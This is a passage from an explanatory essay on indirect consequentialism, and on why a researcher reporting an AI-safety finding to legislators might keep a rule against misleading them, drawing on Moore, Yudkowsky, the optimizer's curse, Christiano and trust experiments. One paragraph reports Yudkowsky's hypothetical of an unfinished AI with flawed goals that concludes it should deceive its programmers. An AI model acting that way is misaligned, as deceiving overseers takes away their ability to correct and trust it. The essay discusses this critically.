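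The two philosophers also describe different states of mind. A person at Hare's intuitive level usually keeps a principle because she doubts that her own judgment of the case would be more reliable than the principle. If she is sure that the case is an exception, she may break the principle with compunction, like the traveller at the Berlin Wall. Juan is sure that the donation would do more good, but he visits Linda anyway. Hare's account includes a similar man, who can't bring himself to let down his closest friend, but Hare called him misguided. Railton is more at ease with such a person, and says that Juan acts "knowingly and deliberately".

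They agree about how to judge the act, and Baker and Maguire group them together for this reason in *The Alienation Objection to Consequentialism* (2020). On both accounts, a person ought to have the commitments with the best results and ought to do the act with the best results, even when the two conflict. Baker and Maguire contrast this with theories on which a person ought to do whatever follows from the commitments she ought to have. Such a theory would approve of Juan's trip, as Adams's would if the most useful conscience demanded it. In Hare's vocabulary, the trip is good but neither right nor rational.

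### Two meanings of "sophisticated"

On the EA Forum, "sophisticated" can also describe a consequentialist who simply counts less visible effects. The utilitarian philosopher Richard Yetter Chappell also includes correcting for bias. His *Naïve vs Prudent Utilitarianism* (2022) illustrates the idea with three archers trying to hit the same target. A naive archer ignores the wind and misses. A more sophisticated one aims to one side so that the wind carries the arrow to the target, and a master makes the adjustment without thinking.

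Chappell calls the ethical version of this skill "prudence" and distinguishes it from Railton's position and two others. The table applies his classification to the researcher.

| Kind of utilitarian | What she thinks about right acts | Why she reports the finding accurately |
|---|---|---|
| Prudent | They have the best results | After correcting her estimate, she expects accuracy to do more good |
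| Sophisticated, in Railton's sense | They have the best results | She cares about not misleading people, and expects this motive to be for the best |
| Self-effacing | She has given up utilitarianism because giving it up was for the best | Her new moral view requires it |
| Rule utilitarian | They conform to the rules that would do the most good if people generally accepted them | Those rules forbid misleading people |

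The top two rows differ in what the researcher wants. In *The Alienation Objection*, a chapter of an online textbook, Chappell (2023) explains that a multi-level utilitarian uses rules as a strategy for reaching utilitarian goals. A sophisticated utilitarian also acquires other goals, wanting some things for their own sake because it is useful to want them. Hare fits neither description neatly. He defended principles by their usefulness, but he wanted people to hold them with feelings strong enough to cause compunction.

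A merely prudent researcher will still exaggerate if her corrected sum is +0.2. Chappell thinks a corrected sum will almost never favour violating someone's rights, because calculations that favour doing so are known to be unreliable. One reader replied that the distinction breaks down once people assign infinite value to preventing extinction, and that many prudent utilitarians would still endorse stealing to fund AI safety research. A sophisticated consequentialist in Railton's sense, by contrast, might believe the corrected sum and still refuse to act on it, as Juan does. Like Chappell, Railton accepts act consequentialism and rejects rule consequentialism.

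### Commitments one would end for the greater good

Critics have asked whether a commitment that depends on its results is a real commitment. Cocking and Oakley (1995), in *Indirect consequentialism, friendship, and the problem of alienation*, argue that Railton misidentified the source of alienation. He removed consequentialism from a person's motives within a friendship but kept it as a disposition that sets the terms on which the person would begin or end the friendship. Cocking and Oakley think that these terms help to determine what kind of relationship it is.

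Baker and Maguire retell Cocking and Oakley's example of an ambitious philosopher who befriends a famous professor to advance in the profession. The philosopher has friendly motives day to day but is disposed to end the friendship if it stops being useful. Cocking and Oakley say that this is not real friendship, and that the same is true if someone would end a friendship for the greater good.

Railton had anticipated part of this. "Contingency is not expendability," he wrote, and people do end real friendships when circumstances change. He thought a critic would have to show that Juan's particular condition would destroy his relationship with Linda, especially since people often value each other's moral character. Baker and Maguire have some sympathy with this. They imagine an epidemiologist, before long-distance communication, who may have to move overseas at short notice to treat a rare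 disease. She and her friend can still have a valuable friendship, even though they both know she may have to leave.

In *Can an indirect consequentialist be a real friend?*, Elinor Mason (1998) defends Railton by changing what the condition applies to. Mason points out that a consequentialist would know that her friendships would suffer if she were disposed to end each one as soon as it stopped being for the best. If real friendships are worth having, she should have a general disposition towards friendship. She would give up that disposition if it turned out not to be for the best, but she would not test each friendship separately. Woodcock describes Mason's example of Sam, who should give up his disposition towards friendship altogether because he contracts a disease that makes him violent and a pathological liar.

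Robert Card objected that this makes the disposition too rigid. As Woodcock reports the argument, someone whose friend was drawing them into crime and drug use could, on Mason's account, end that friendship only by giving up the disposition behind all their other friendships. Woodcock adds the case of a friend who wants help embezzling money from innocent investors. A person can refuse, and end the friendship if necessary, without becoming friendless. Woodcock concludes that people need dispositions they can sometimes overrule, though not so readily that they lose the benefits of having them.

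Cocking and Oakley's objection has most force against a rule if the condition for keeping the rule applies to each occasion. Suppose the researcher is honest only when honesty has the best expected results in the case at hand. Then she has only a rule of thumb, even if she feels attached to it, and legislators would be unwise to treat her as committed to accuracy. But if she would drop the rule only on finding that it did harm in general, they could rely on her in a particular briefing even when she thought a lie would help.

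Under Mason's reply, therefore, the researcher may replace her rule for all future cases if she learns that it does harm overall, but she may not set it aside for one close vote. Card's objection applies to this rule as well. If the researcher were the traveller at the Berlin Wall with a refugee in her luggage, she could lie to the guards only by giving up her rule against deceit altogether.

Philosophers' attempts to rescue Mason's idea suggest how to write a better rule. Matthew Tedesco, whose view Woodcock also describes, argues that the disposition only covered relationships with the features that make friendship worth having, so the embezzler falls outside it. Candace Upton's *Context, Character and Consequentialist Friendships* (2008) defends a context-sensitive account of character traits. The researcher could similarly restrict her rule to people who rely on her for an account of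 her results. She could then lie to the border guards without breaking it, but not exaggerate her finding to the legislature.

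## Why a calculation in favour of breaking a rule is probably mistaken

Railton stipulates that Juan knows the donation would do more good than the trip. The researcher has only an estimate that overstating her finding would have the best results, and such estimates may usually be wrong. If hers is probably wrong, she can keep her rule against misleading people without giving up any benefit she has good reason to expect. She also doesn't need to be willing, as Juan is, to act against her own belief about what would do more good.

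### Moore's argument

The British philosopher G. E. Moore gave a classic version of this argument in *Ethics in Relation to Conduct*, a chapter of his *Principia Ethica* (1903). Moore held that people ought to do whatever has the best results, yet he concluded that nobody should ever break a generally useful rule. He reasoned like this:

1. No kind of act has the best results in every case, so there must be some cases in which breaking an established rule would be best.
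2. If keeping a rule is useful in a large majority of cases, then breaking it in any particular case is probably wrong.
3. People know so little about the effects of a particular act, and about the value of those effects, that their judgement of one case can hardly outweigh this general probability.
4. When people ask whether to break a rule, they usually have a strong desire for something that breaking it would bring, and the desire biases their judgement.
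5. People therefore can't tell which cases are the exceptions, and they should never break the rule.

Desire affects when people calculate as well as how. The researcher asks herself whether to mislead anyone only when a vote is close and she badly wants the law to pass, so she calculates when she is least impartial.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moore's Moral Philosophy* (2005) describes this as a very conservative form of indirect consequentialism, since Moore would have people keep the rule even when the evidence for breaking it seems compelling. But he recommended this only for rules that are generally useful and generally practised. Where theft is common, he thought, one person's honesty about property may do little good. If every group that briefs the legislature exaggerates, and the legislators discount what they hear, Moore's argument gives the researcher less support.

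Bertrand Russell noticed a contradiction in Moore's 1903 position. Moore defined what a person ought to do by an act's actual results, which meant that people ought to break a rule in the exceptional cases where doing so has better results, yet he also said that they ought never to break it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Russell's Moral Philosophy*, Russell proposed that people ought to do what they have reason to believe will have the best results. He remarked that the world might have gained if certain people had been strangled in infancy, but that nobody could blame the women who brought them up for not doing it. Moore instead solved the problem by dropping the advice about rules, which he had done by the time he published *Ethics* in 1912.

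Russell's amendment fits the researcher's case better. If breaking her rule has worse expected results once she allows for her own unreliability, then giving an accurate briefing, as her rule requires, is also the right act by the standard of expected value.

Even with the amendment, Moore's premises do not justify the word "never". They show at most that breaking the rule is probably wrong, and a bet that will probably lose can still be sensible if the prize is large enough. He also gave no figures for how unreliable people's judgement is.

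### Yudkowsky's two grounds for an injunction

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer on AI risk, reached a similar conclusion in 2008 in *Ethical Injunctions*, which defends rules against doing certain things even when they seem right. He argued, for example, that you should never murder an innocent person who has helped you, because you are far more likely to have made a mistake than to have found a case where the murder is right.

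In *Ends Don't Justify Means (Among Humans)*, Yudkowsky called the human brain "corrupted hardware". He suggested that evolution shaped people to seize power while sincerely believing that they do it for everyone's good. In his account, a revolutionary starts out convinced that he is morally better than the current rulers and ends up as corrupt as they were, without having planned it, because ancestors who did the same left more descendants. The bias feels like a plain fact about the world, so being sincere doesn't protect him from it. Yudkowsky therefore recommends the rule "do not cheat to seize power even for the good of the tribe."

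This answers a difficulty in Hare's account, which explained how people deceive themselves to get out of trouble but not how they might do so for a cause. On Yudkowsky's view, the people who feel most altruistic may be serving themselves without knowing it. But his explanation is a conjecture about evolution, and he mentions supporting historical statistics without giving any. It also fits some acts better than others. Someone who seizes power obviously gains by it, but the researcher would gain much less, so the conjecture gives her a weaker reason to distrust herself.

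Yudkowsky's other reason concerns the act rather than the person. Some kinds of act usually go well but occasionally fail disastrously, for reasons the person deciding never thought of. He calls them "black swan bets", after rare events that nobody forecasts. His main example is self-deception. A comforting false belief may do someone good for years, but if she then finds a lump and prays instead of going to a doctor, the harm can cancel all the earlier benefits.

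He thinks lies carry a similar risk, because a liar has to protect each lie from every truth that might expose it. People had urged him to lie about the "intelligence explosion", a runaway process in which AI systems improve themselves, to win more support, and he found that they had no idea of the risks of doing so. The researcher has at least included exposure by a journalist in her calculation. She may not have considered that another group could design its safety tests around the behaviour she exaggerated, or that the model's developer could use the exaggeration to discredit her next ten findings.

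A past record of good predictions does not remove this risk. *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions* (2026) constructs a mathematical example in which a statistical model is accurate and well calibrated on past data from randomly assigned treatments. Yet when someone uses the model to choose the best treatment, it predicts a large benefit and the true benefit is zero. The model is reliable on the kinds of case in the data, but the search for the best treatment leads to a kind where it isn't. The example doesn't show how often this problem arises. Still, a researcher who has given legislators accurate briefings for twenty years may predict very well how they respond to those and have little idea what would follow from a misleading one.

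### One verdict in six

Moore gave no figures, but we can take some from the researcher's 100 occasions. Misleading people was best on two of them, and she recognised both, but she also judged it best on ten occasions when it was harmful. She was therefore right in two of 12 cases, so when she concludes that breaking the rule would be best, she has a one in six chance of being right.

Her judgement of individual cases has some value, because a verdict in favour of misleading raises the chance that misleading is best from one in 50 to one in six. Moore was right that her judgement does not outweigh the general probability, but only because good occasions are so rare. She correctly classified 88 of the 98 harmful occasions, but the ten she got wrong outnumber the two good ones.

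Whether she should act on such a verdict also depends on what she stands to gain and lose. For every verdict that is right, five are wrong. With a loss of 20 each time she is wrong, a breach pays only if the gain when she is right exceeds 5 × 20 = 100. In the example the gain was 50, so the average result of acting on a verdict is

1/6 × 50 − 5/6 × 20 ≈ −8.3

Over 12 verdicts, that makes the loss of 100 that counted against the permissive principle when Hare's acceptance utility was the test.

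The break-even point is therefore a ratio of gain to loss, here 5 to 1. It changes with her error rate:

| Harmful occasions she mistakes for good ones | Verdicts for misleading that are right | Gain must exceed the loss by a factor of |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 of 4 | 1 |
| 5 | 2 of 7 | 2.5 |
| 10 | 2 of 12 | 5 |
| 48 | 2 of 50 | 24 |
| 98 | 2 of 100 | 49 |

In the bottom row she approves of misleading people every time, so her approval is uninformative and the chance that she is right to mislead them is still one in 50. Even then, a gain more than 49 times the loss would make it worthwhile to mislead people on all 100 occasions. So in this example, unreliable judgement justifies a rule only while the ratio of gain to loss stays below some limit, even when that judgement is only as good as chance. A rule without any limit would require that good occasions never occur, which Moore denied, or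 that her judgement is worse than chance and picks out the harmful ones.

The figures are invented, and nobody has counted how often people in her position are right. But the calculation shows which facts matter. It also shows that someone who judges nine cases in ten correctly can still be wrong about most of the breaches she approves, without being foolish or dishonest.

### The optimizer's curse

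Her estimate of the gain is probably too high as well. Smith and Winkler (2006), in *The Optimizer's Curse*, showed that people who choose the option with the highest estimated value should expect it to turn out worse than they estimated, even if each estimate on its own is as likely to be too low as too high. This is because choosing the highest estimate favours options that were overestimated as well as options that are good.

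Suppose three options are all worth zero, and each estimate of their value has a random error with a standard deviation of 1. The highest estimate will be 0.85 on average, so whoever chooses that option can expect to be disappointed by 0.85. The disappointment shrinks when one option really is better than the others, but Smith and Winkler reported in a 2007 correction that it shrinks more slowly than they had first thought. When the true values are one standard deviation apart, the expected disappointment is 0.54, not 0.22, although the chooser picks the best option 73% of the time.

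*The optimizer's curse* (2026), a post on a statistics blog, points out that the curse shows only that the estimate for the chosen option was too optimistic. People often take it to show that the option was a bad choice, but if the researcher is equally uncertain about all her options, the one that looks best is still her best bet.

Choosing the option with the highest estimate goes wrong when some estimates are much more uncertain than others. In *The best cause will disappoint you*, the pseudonymous blogger titotal simulated a choice among 30 charitable projects. Their real effects were all drawn from the same distribution, with a standard deviation of 100 lives saved. The errors in the estimates had a standard deviation of 50 lives for 15 "grounded" projects and 200 for 15 "speculative" ones. A speculative project had the highest estimate 93% of the time, and it was usually the wrong choice.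 Ignoring the speculative projects and choosing the grounded one with the highest estimate saved nearly twice as many lives as choosing the highest estimate overall.

A researcher who wants a law to pass can roughly predict the effects of an accurate briefing, because legislatures hear many of them. The effects of a misleading one are harder to predict, because they depend on who finds out, when, and how they react. If she compares several ways of helping the law to pass, the dishonest ones will tend to have the most uncertain estimates, so they will rank first more often than they should.

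Smith and Winkler's remedy is to move each estimate towards what one would have expected before looking at the case. The corrected value is

corrected value = w × estimate + (1 − w) × prior expectation

where the weight w is 1 / (1 + (spread of errors ÷ spread of true values)²). In titotal's simulation the weight was 0.8 for grounded projects and 0.2 for speculative ones.

The researcher's prior expectation is the average result of misleading people on all 100 occasions, which is (2 × 50 − 98 × 20) ÷ 100 = −18.6. If she estimates a gain of 50 this time and her estimate has a weight of 0.2, the corrected value is 10 − 14.9, or about −5. With a weight of 0.8, it would be about +36. These results are only a rough guide, because the formula assumes bell-shaped distributions, which the 100 occasions don't have. But they give a more flexible version of Moore's argument, in which a rule's general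 record counts heavily against an unreliable estimate and much less against a reliable one.

The curse also applies when many people judge the same breach. *Decision System Engineering* (2026) considers several evaluators who share the same bias and differ only in their random errors. The highest estimate then always comes from the evaluator with the largest upward error, and the expected overestimate grows with the number of evaluators. Suppose ten people at the researcher's organisation privately consider exaggerating the finding. If only the most enthusiastic one does it, the breach happens despite the other nine's sound judgement. Scott Alexander makes a related point in *What Deontological Bars?* (2026), a blog post about what people debating AI risk call "deontological bars", rules one may not break even for good results. Some people might be brilliant enough forecasters to tell that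 a particular assassination would turn out well, but far more people think they can do this than actually can.

### When the stakes are very large

This is much less reassuring when the possible gain is enormous. Suppose the researcher gains a million when she is right and still loses 20 when she is wrong. With one chance in six of being right, misleading people has an expected value of about +166,650. She would break even if she were right only about once in 50,000 times. The argument from error then favours the breach, and Moore's point that the breach is probably wrong does not change this.

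Russell argued against the Bolsheviks, who reasoned in this way, that nobody knows enough about society to justify great suffering now for a distant gain. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains this kind of argument with the example of someone who shoots hostages to bring about a classless society. The hostages will certainly die, but the chance that their deaths will bring about that society is tiny, and it might come about without the shooting. The researcher should likewise count only the difference that her exaggeration makes to the law's chances, and then only the difference that the law makes to the risk. Both may be small, although a small fraction of a million can still be far more than 20.

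A better reply is that the loss may exceed 20, because people may ignore her later warnings if she is exposed. This can make a catastrophe more likely, and her opponents can use the episode against everyone who works on AI safety. Discrediting a cause does more harm when the cause can do more good. Chappell makes a similar point about the reputation of utilitarianism. If each committed utilitarian can save many lives, an act that puts many people off the view does immense harm.

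Suppose a successful exaggeration lowers the probability of catastrophe by x and a mistaken one raises it by y. Let C be how bad the catastrophe would be, and p the chance that her verdict is right. Leaving out smaller effects, the exaggeration pays only if

p × x × C > (1 − p) × y × C

The harm the catastrophe would do, C, appears on both sides and cancels out. If the chance of success, p, is one in six, she should exaggerate only if x, the amount by which success would lower the risk, is more than five times y, the amount by which failure would raise it. This holds whether the catastrophe would kill a thousand people or everyone alive. If success would lower the risk by 0.01 percentage points and failure would raise it by 0.004, the ratio is 2.5 to 1 and she should keep the rule. If failure would raise it by only 0.001 points, the ratio is 10 to 1 and she should break it.

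So very large stakes do not favour a breach if they enlarge the gain and the loss alike. They favour it when the gain is a lower risk of catastrophe and the loss is something ordinary, such as one person's career. The researcher has hardly any evidence about x or y. There is some reason to think y is not much smaller than x, since a single law is only one of many things that affect the risk, and a loss of trust could weaken many later warnings. Someone who believes this vote is the last chance to prevent a disaster will reply that no later warnings will matter, and for that person the ratio could be very high.

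An enormous estimate may also be a sign of error. Suppose the real effects of a group of acts have an average of zero and a standard deviation of 100, the errors have a standard deviation of 200, and the researcher estimates that one act is worth 500. Smith and Winkler's formula reduces this to 100. If her estimate and the standard deviation of her errors are both ten times larger, the formula reduces the estimate from 5,000 to about 12, so the larger estimate ends up with the lower corrected value. A commenter on the EA Forum post *The optimizer's curse and wrong-way reductions* raised a similar worry about comparisons between causes, because estimates of the value of AI safety research are far more uncertain than estimates of the short-term benefits of giving poor people cash.

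But the result changes if the real effects are also ten times more spread out. The weight then returns to 0.2, and the estimate of 5,000 falls only to 1,000. titotal stresses that the correction depends on the ratio of the two spreads, not on uncertainty alone. If advanced AI really could kill everyone, some decisions about it have enormous effects, and the researcher can't dismiss a large estimate just because it is large.

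### Correcting the calculation

If bias and error are the problem, the researcher could allow for them by lowering her estimate of the gain and raising her estimate of the harm to cover harms she has not thought of. She could then break the rule if the estimated gain still outweighs the estimated harm. This is roughly what Chappell calls prudence.

Yudkowsky considers the same proposal, with robbing banks as the example, and asks, "Who says that meta-reasoning is immune from corruption?" He compares the person to an unfinished AI system whose programmers have made a mistake in its goals. If the system concludes that it should deceive them, the mistake probably caused that conclusion. Yudkowsky would want the system to shut down automatically at that point, without first considering whether shutting down was a good idea, because the faulty goals would affect that decision too.

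The researcher's verdicts in favour of misleading people are right one time in six, or about 17%. With a gain of 50 and a loss of 20, she should act on them only if they are right more than two times in seven, or about 29%. A small overestimate of her reliability would therefore be enough to reverse the result. If she wants the law badly enough to put her reliability at a third, her corrected calculation will favour going ahead, and she will feel more confident than before because she has taken her bias into account.

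Correcting for the optimizer's curse is also difficult. Smith and Winkler's formula requires knowing how much real effects vary and how much errors vary, but people usually see only the two combined. titotal notes that a bad correction can introduce new errors and leave someone worse off. The charity evaluator GiveWell has experiments to work from and reduces some uncertain estimates, but it makes no explicit correction for the optimizer's curse. For example, it multiplies the measured benefit of certain deworming programmes by 0.13 because the evidence for higher incomes comes almost entirely from follow-ups to one experiment. The researcher has no experiments on misleading legislatures, so her multiplier would be little more than a guess.

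Another EA Forum post, *The dangers of a little knowledge*, describes people who know enough to question the usual guardrails but not enough to manage without them. A researcher who has read about bias could be one of them. She knows that the ban on lying is not a basic moral truth for a consequentialist, and she can name the errors she is likely to make, but she doesn't know how large they are.

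Yudkowsky's reply has a weakness. If corruption can affect reasoning about one's own reasoning, it can also affect the reasoning that led someone to adopt an injunction. He needs a reason to trust one more than the other, and the best reason is timing. He warns against waiting until you are really tempted before asking whether you are cleverer than your ethics. When the researcher helped to write her group's policy on reporting results, she had no vote to win, and her colleagues could criticise her reasoning. A correction made then deserves more trust than one made the night before a vote. This counts against working out a required ratio of gain to loss afresh for each case, but it does not rule out exceptions, because she could have written such a ratio into the policy.

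Yudkowsky stops short of an absolute rule. He discusses the Norwegian saboteurs who sank the ferry *Hydro* in the Second World War to keep a shipment of heavy water from Germany's nuclear programme. A watchman found them on board, believed their story that they were escaping the Gestapo, and let them stay. Knut Haukelid, one of the saboteurs, considered warning him but decided that this might endanger the mission. Eighteen people died. Yudkowsky thinks Germany very probably would not have built a bomb anyway, yet he "can't say a word against it." He also doubts that he could endorse injunctions that hold whatever a person knows. In *Ends Don't Justify Means (Among Humans)*, he points out that every legal system has an implicit answer to how many innocent people it may jail in order to catch the guilty. He describes the rule against letting ends justify means as consequentialist reasoning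 "at one meta-level up". A rule justified in this way can hardly apply regardless of how large the gains from breaking it are relative to the losses.

### Bias towards keeping the rule

Moore and Yudkowsky assume that bias makes people too ready to break rules, but it can also make them too reluctant. Most people judge a liar more harshly than someone who told the truth and let a good law fail. The researcher may want her colleagues' approval, and if she prides herself on her integrity, a lie would damage her self-image. She might then exaggerate the risk of exposure, or stop calculating as soon as she found a respectable reason to be accurate.

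Yudkowsky accepts the principle behind this objection. He imagines minds with the opposite fault, which overestimate how much they harm others when they act for their own benefit. They would refuse to breathe for fear of using up someone else's oxygen, and they would need a rule that "the ends do not prohibit the means". Which rule people need therefore depends on which way they err. His evidence about which way they err is mostly his own experience. He says people who think themselves cleverer than their ethics always argue for less strictness. But people who wrongly keep a rule have little reason to argue with him about it, so he would seldom hear of their mistakes.

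A verdict in favour of breaking a rule is also more credible when it comes from someone biased towards keeping rules. Suppose the researcher is so reluctant to mislead anyone that she recognises only one of the two good occasions, but mistakes only one harmful occasion for a good one. Half of her verdicts in favour of misleading people are then right, and acting on both gains 50 − 20 = 30, so the permissive principle does better for her than the firm rule. But she can't safely assume she is this kind of person, since an overconfident researcher might describe herself the same way.

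The direction of the bias probably depends on the act and on the people around the agent. If the researcher's colleagues all regard the law as vital, they may admire her for exaggerating and resent her for being accurate, so her wish for approval inclines her to break the rule. If her colleagues prize honesty above everything, the same wish inclines her to keep it. Moore's premise about desire hardly applies where a lie would harm her considerably and please nobody she knows, but the optimizer's curse still applies because it doesn't depend on bias.

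## What reliable rule-keeping gains in trust and self-control

Suppose the researcher is right that overstating her finding to the legislature would do slightly more good this time than describing it accurately. She may still have reason to be someone who never overstates her findings. Legislators decide how much to rely on her by considering what she is likely to say, and her later conduct depends partly on what she has done before. Some of these effects belong in her calculation, such as the trust she would lose if a journalist exposed her. But people also relied on her before the briefing because of what they expected of her. That benefit comes from her disposition, so she can't find it by adding up the results of a single act.

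### Could act utilitarians believe one another?

The Australian lawyer and philosopher D. H. Hodgson gave the best-known argument about reliance in *Consequences of Utilitarianism* (1967). Peped's *Summary* (2015) of a reply to Hodgson quotes his claim that acting on the act-utilitarian principle would probably have worse consequences than acting on more specific moral rules, even if nobody misapplied the principle.

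Hodgson imagined a society of highly rational act utilitarians who all know this about each other. Suppose a woman in this society tells a man that the bridge ahead is down. Telling him the truth does good only if he believes her, and he will believe her only if he expects her to be truthful. But she is truthful only when that has the best results, which depends on whether he will believe her. Since both of them know this, she has no reason to tell the truth and he has no reason to believe her. Promises have the same problem. These people would lose the benefits of communication even though none of them had made a mistake.

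The American philosopher David Lewis replied in *Utilitarianism and Truthfulness* (1972). In the abstract on PhilArchive, he says Hodgson tacitly assumed that these utilitarians can reason only from what Hodgson stipulated about them. Lewis imagined two of them in separate rooms, each with a red button and a green one. They do good only if they press the same colour, and one sends the other a message that she has pressed red. The recipient may know that people like her tell the truth when it is useful for others to have true beliefs. Such truthfulness doesn't follow from their being rational utilitarians, but it is consistent with it, and knowing about it gives him a good reason to press red.

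Peter Singer's *Is Act-Utilitarianism Self-Defeating?* (1972) added that utilitarians would have reason to create such expectations. Communication is so valuable that, to establish the practice of truth-telling, they should make a habit of it themselves.

The philosopher Adrian Piper thinks replies of this kind assume what they need to prove. People can predict whether someone will keep an agreement to play tennis, or tell the truth about a button, only if their society already has practices of making agreements and telling the truth. In *Rationality and the Structure of the Self, Volume I*, Piper argues that anyone who wants to refute Hodgson has to show how such practices could begin.

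The researcher can leave that dispute open, since she lives among people who already expect each other to tell the truth. Hodgson also discussed a case closer to hers, in which a lone act utilitarian lives among people who are not. Even if this person always applies the principle correctly, accepting it can prevent good results. For instance, a friend who knows how the act utilitarian makes decisions may never tell him a secret.

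The same thing can happen to her briefings. Suppose she reports 100 findings over her career, and 20 of them are truly alarming. If she is always accurate, legislators can act on every alarming briefing. If she makes ten of the other 80 findings sound alarming, a third of her 30 alarming briefings are false. Legislators who know she does this can't tell which ones are false, so they will discount all 30. Each exaggeration might have done good if legislators had believed it, but they would believe it only if they didn't know her policy.

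### Choosing as if others could predict you

In *Consequentialist-recommendation consequentialism* (2013), the American AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano described a theory that recommends whatever act would have the best consequences if the theory recommended it. Someone who follows it keeps a friend's secret, because the friend would not have confided in a person whose theory recommended betrayal.

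Christiano gave a simpler version in *Integrity for consequentialists* (2016). He compares the consequences of his options as any consequentialist would, except that he pretends choosing an option causes everyone to know he is the kind of person who chooses it. When he considers breaking a promise, he therefore counts what would have been lost if the other person had known he would break it. That loss is often very large, because he usually makes a promise in order to be believed.

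Overstating the finding was worthwhile only if it had more than a 37.5% chance of success. If the legislators knew that the researcher exaggerated before close votes, they would give little weight to her description of the behaviour as routine. The chance of success would fall well below 37.5%, and they would also take her accurate briefings less seriously. Most useful lies would likewise stop working if people expected them.

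The traveller at the Berlin Wall does better, because he loses nothing by being known to lie to protect refugees. If the guards knew this about him, they would search his luggage and find Fräulein Schmidt, but they would also find her if he told them the truth.

The researcher's choice today can't change what legislators believed yesterday, so the pretence may seem odd. Christiano answers that people form expectations of him from their experience of him and of people like him, his reputation, their reasoning about what he would do, and their judgement of his character. Each of these gives him some reason to act as he would want them to expect, and he thinks that together the reasons support roughly the same choices as the pretence. Some of the reasons depend on a disputed theory of rational choice, but others are based on ordinary effects. If the researcher is caught, legislators may distrust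 other safety researchers too, much as the collapse of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX in 2022 hurt effective altruists who had no part in it.

Christiano does not want consequentialists to adopt firm rules such as "my word is inviolable". He thinks such rules are too demanding, because the people he knows who take promises most seriously hardly ever make any. He also thinks the rules achieve too little, because someone bound only by the literal content of their word is not much of an ally. He treats breaking his word as a downside to weigh against others. If refusing to answer a question would reveal something he wants to keep private, he will probably lie.

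So Christiano still decides by calculating, but his calculation includes something unusual, namely what would happen if others knew what he does. The researcher could misjudge that too. But it is much easier to judge than how one exaggeration will affect the risk of extinction, and her wish for the law to pass is less likely to distort her answer.

### Experiments on whom people trust

These arguments assume that people trust someone more if they expect her to keep her rules. In Edge's *Inferring Trustworthiness From Moral Decision Making*, the psychologist Daniel Kahneman says that if he takes a consequentialist position, others can't trust him, because he might decide to break a rule when dealing with them.

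Psychologists have tested this with the footbridge dilemma, in which a runaway trolley will kill five workers unless someone pushes a large stranger off a bridge into its path. In *Inference of trustworthiness from intuitive moral judgments*, Everett, Pizarro and Crockett (2016) showed two other people's answers to Americans recruited online. One person would push the stranger because saving five lives is better than saving one, and the other would not because killing is just wrong, even if it has good consequences. The 195 participants in the first study rated the person who refused as more trustworthy by 1.07 standard deviations, a large difference.

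Later studies added a trust game. The participant receives some money, 30 cents in one study, and sends any share of it to the other person. The experimenter multiplies that amount, and the other person decides how much to return, so sending more shows more trust. The table gives the average share that participants sent in five of the studies, and the difference, measured in standard deviations.

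| What the other person had judged | Participants | Sent to those who refused to sacrifice | Sent to those who would sacrifice | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pushing the stranger (hypothetical money) | 219 | 63% | 40% | 0.73 |
| Pushing the stranger (real money) | 144 | 59% | 40% | 0.46 |
| Dropping him through a trapdoor | 101 | 67% | 56% | 0.30 |
| Diverting the trolley towards one worker | 122 | 53% | 59% | 0.17, not significant |
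| Killing a trapped soldier to spare him torture | 145 | 51% | 64% | 0.33 |

The bottom two rows complicate Kahneman's explanation. People did not trust a consequentialist less for diverting the trolley, which kills one worker as a side effect rather than using him to stop it. In the soldier's case, they sent more to the person who would break the rule against killing. Everett and his co-authors concluded that people value respect for others' wishes, and a refusal to use others as mere means, more than rigid rule-keeping. A follow-up with 454 participants supported this. When the soldier explicitly asked to be killed, or not to be, participants trusted people more if their judgement followed his wishes.

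If the researcher misled legislators to get a law passed, she would be using them as a means, so her case looks more like the footbridge than the diverted trolley. But the participants were judging opinions about killing in imaginary emergencies, and nobody in the studies had lied. Everett and colleagues stress that they measured how trustworthy people seem, not how trustworthy they are. Participants who would push the stranger themselves mostly showed no preference between the two kinds of partner.

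FORRT's replication database lists one replication of the main result, by Bostyn and Roets in 2017, and records it as successful (*Inference of trustworthiness from intuitive moral judgments*). *Deontologists are not always trusted over utilitarians* (2023) found exceptions, as its title indicates.

During the COVID-19 pandemic, Everett, Colombatto and Crockett led a much larger study in 22 countries, *Moral dilemmas and trust in leaders during a global health crisis* (2021). Participants read about leaders who took one side in a dilemma, such as whether to give scarce ventilators to younger patients first. In the three dilemmas that involved harming some people for the greater good, leaders who gave the utilitarian answer averaged 3.35 on a seven-point trust scale, while those who rejected it averaged 4.95. These averages come from 17,591 people and are adjusted for each person's own view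 of the policy.

In two other dilemmas, the utilitarian leader wanted to send medicine or protective equipment wherever in the world it would do the most good, and the other leader wanted to keep it for their own citizens. This time people trusted the utilitarian more, by 4.51 to 3.98. They therefore seem to distrust a willingness to harm people for the greater good, rather than the wish to do the most good.

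Participants in the study also voted on which leader would control a group's donation to UNICEF, knowing that the leader could keep some of the money. Only about 21% chose the utilitarian in the dilemmas about harm, compared with 50% in the other two. This result is less secure, partly because nearly half the participants failed a comprehension check on the voting task and the researchers excluded them. The effect was also not statistically significant in one of the two planned analyses, although the researchers judged the other a better fit to the data.

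More recent experiments concern advisers, whose role is closer to the researcher's. *People expect artificial moral advisors to be more utilitarian and distrust utilitarian moral advisors* (Myers and Everett, 2025) reports four studies with 2,604 participants. In the first, 1,008 people in Britain read moral advice attributed to either a human expert or an AI system. They trusted the AI less, even when it gave the same advice. They also trusted utilitarian advisers of both kinds less when the advice was to kill someone as a means of saving others. Whether participants agreed with the advice predicted trust much more strongly, but they still trusted advisers who rejected the sacrifice slightly more after the researchers controlled for agreement. *Trust in artificial moral advisors across cultures* (2026) reports that 6,896 people in 12 countries also trusted human advisers more than AI ones,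 particularly when the advice was utilitarian, but still tended to move their own judgements towards the AI's advice.

### Trust in a rule kept for its usefulness

*Consequentialists (in society) should self-modify to have side constraints*, an EA Forum post, gives reasons why people might trust the researcher somewhat less if she has said in public that she keeps her rule because keeping it does good. It is easier to trust a person who abhors lying than one who just doesn't want a reputation as a liar. People may also be wary of someone who values integrity only for its results, since that person might later find an argument for making an exception. The post suggests that consequentialists could instead adopt integrity as a virtue they value for itself, which is close to what Railton recommends.

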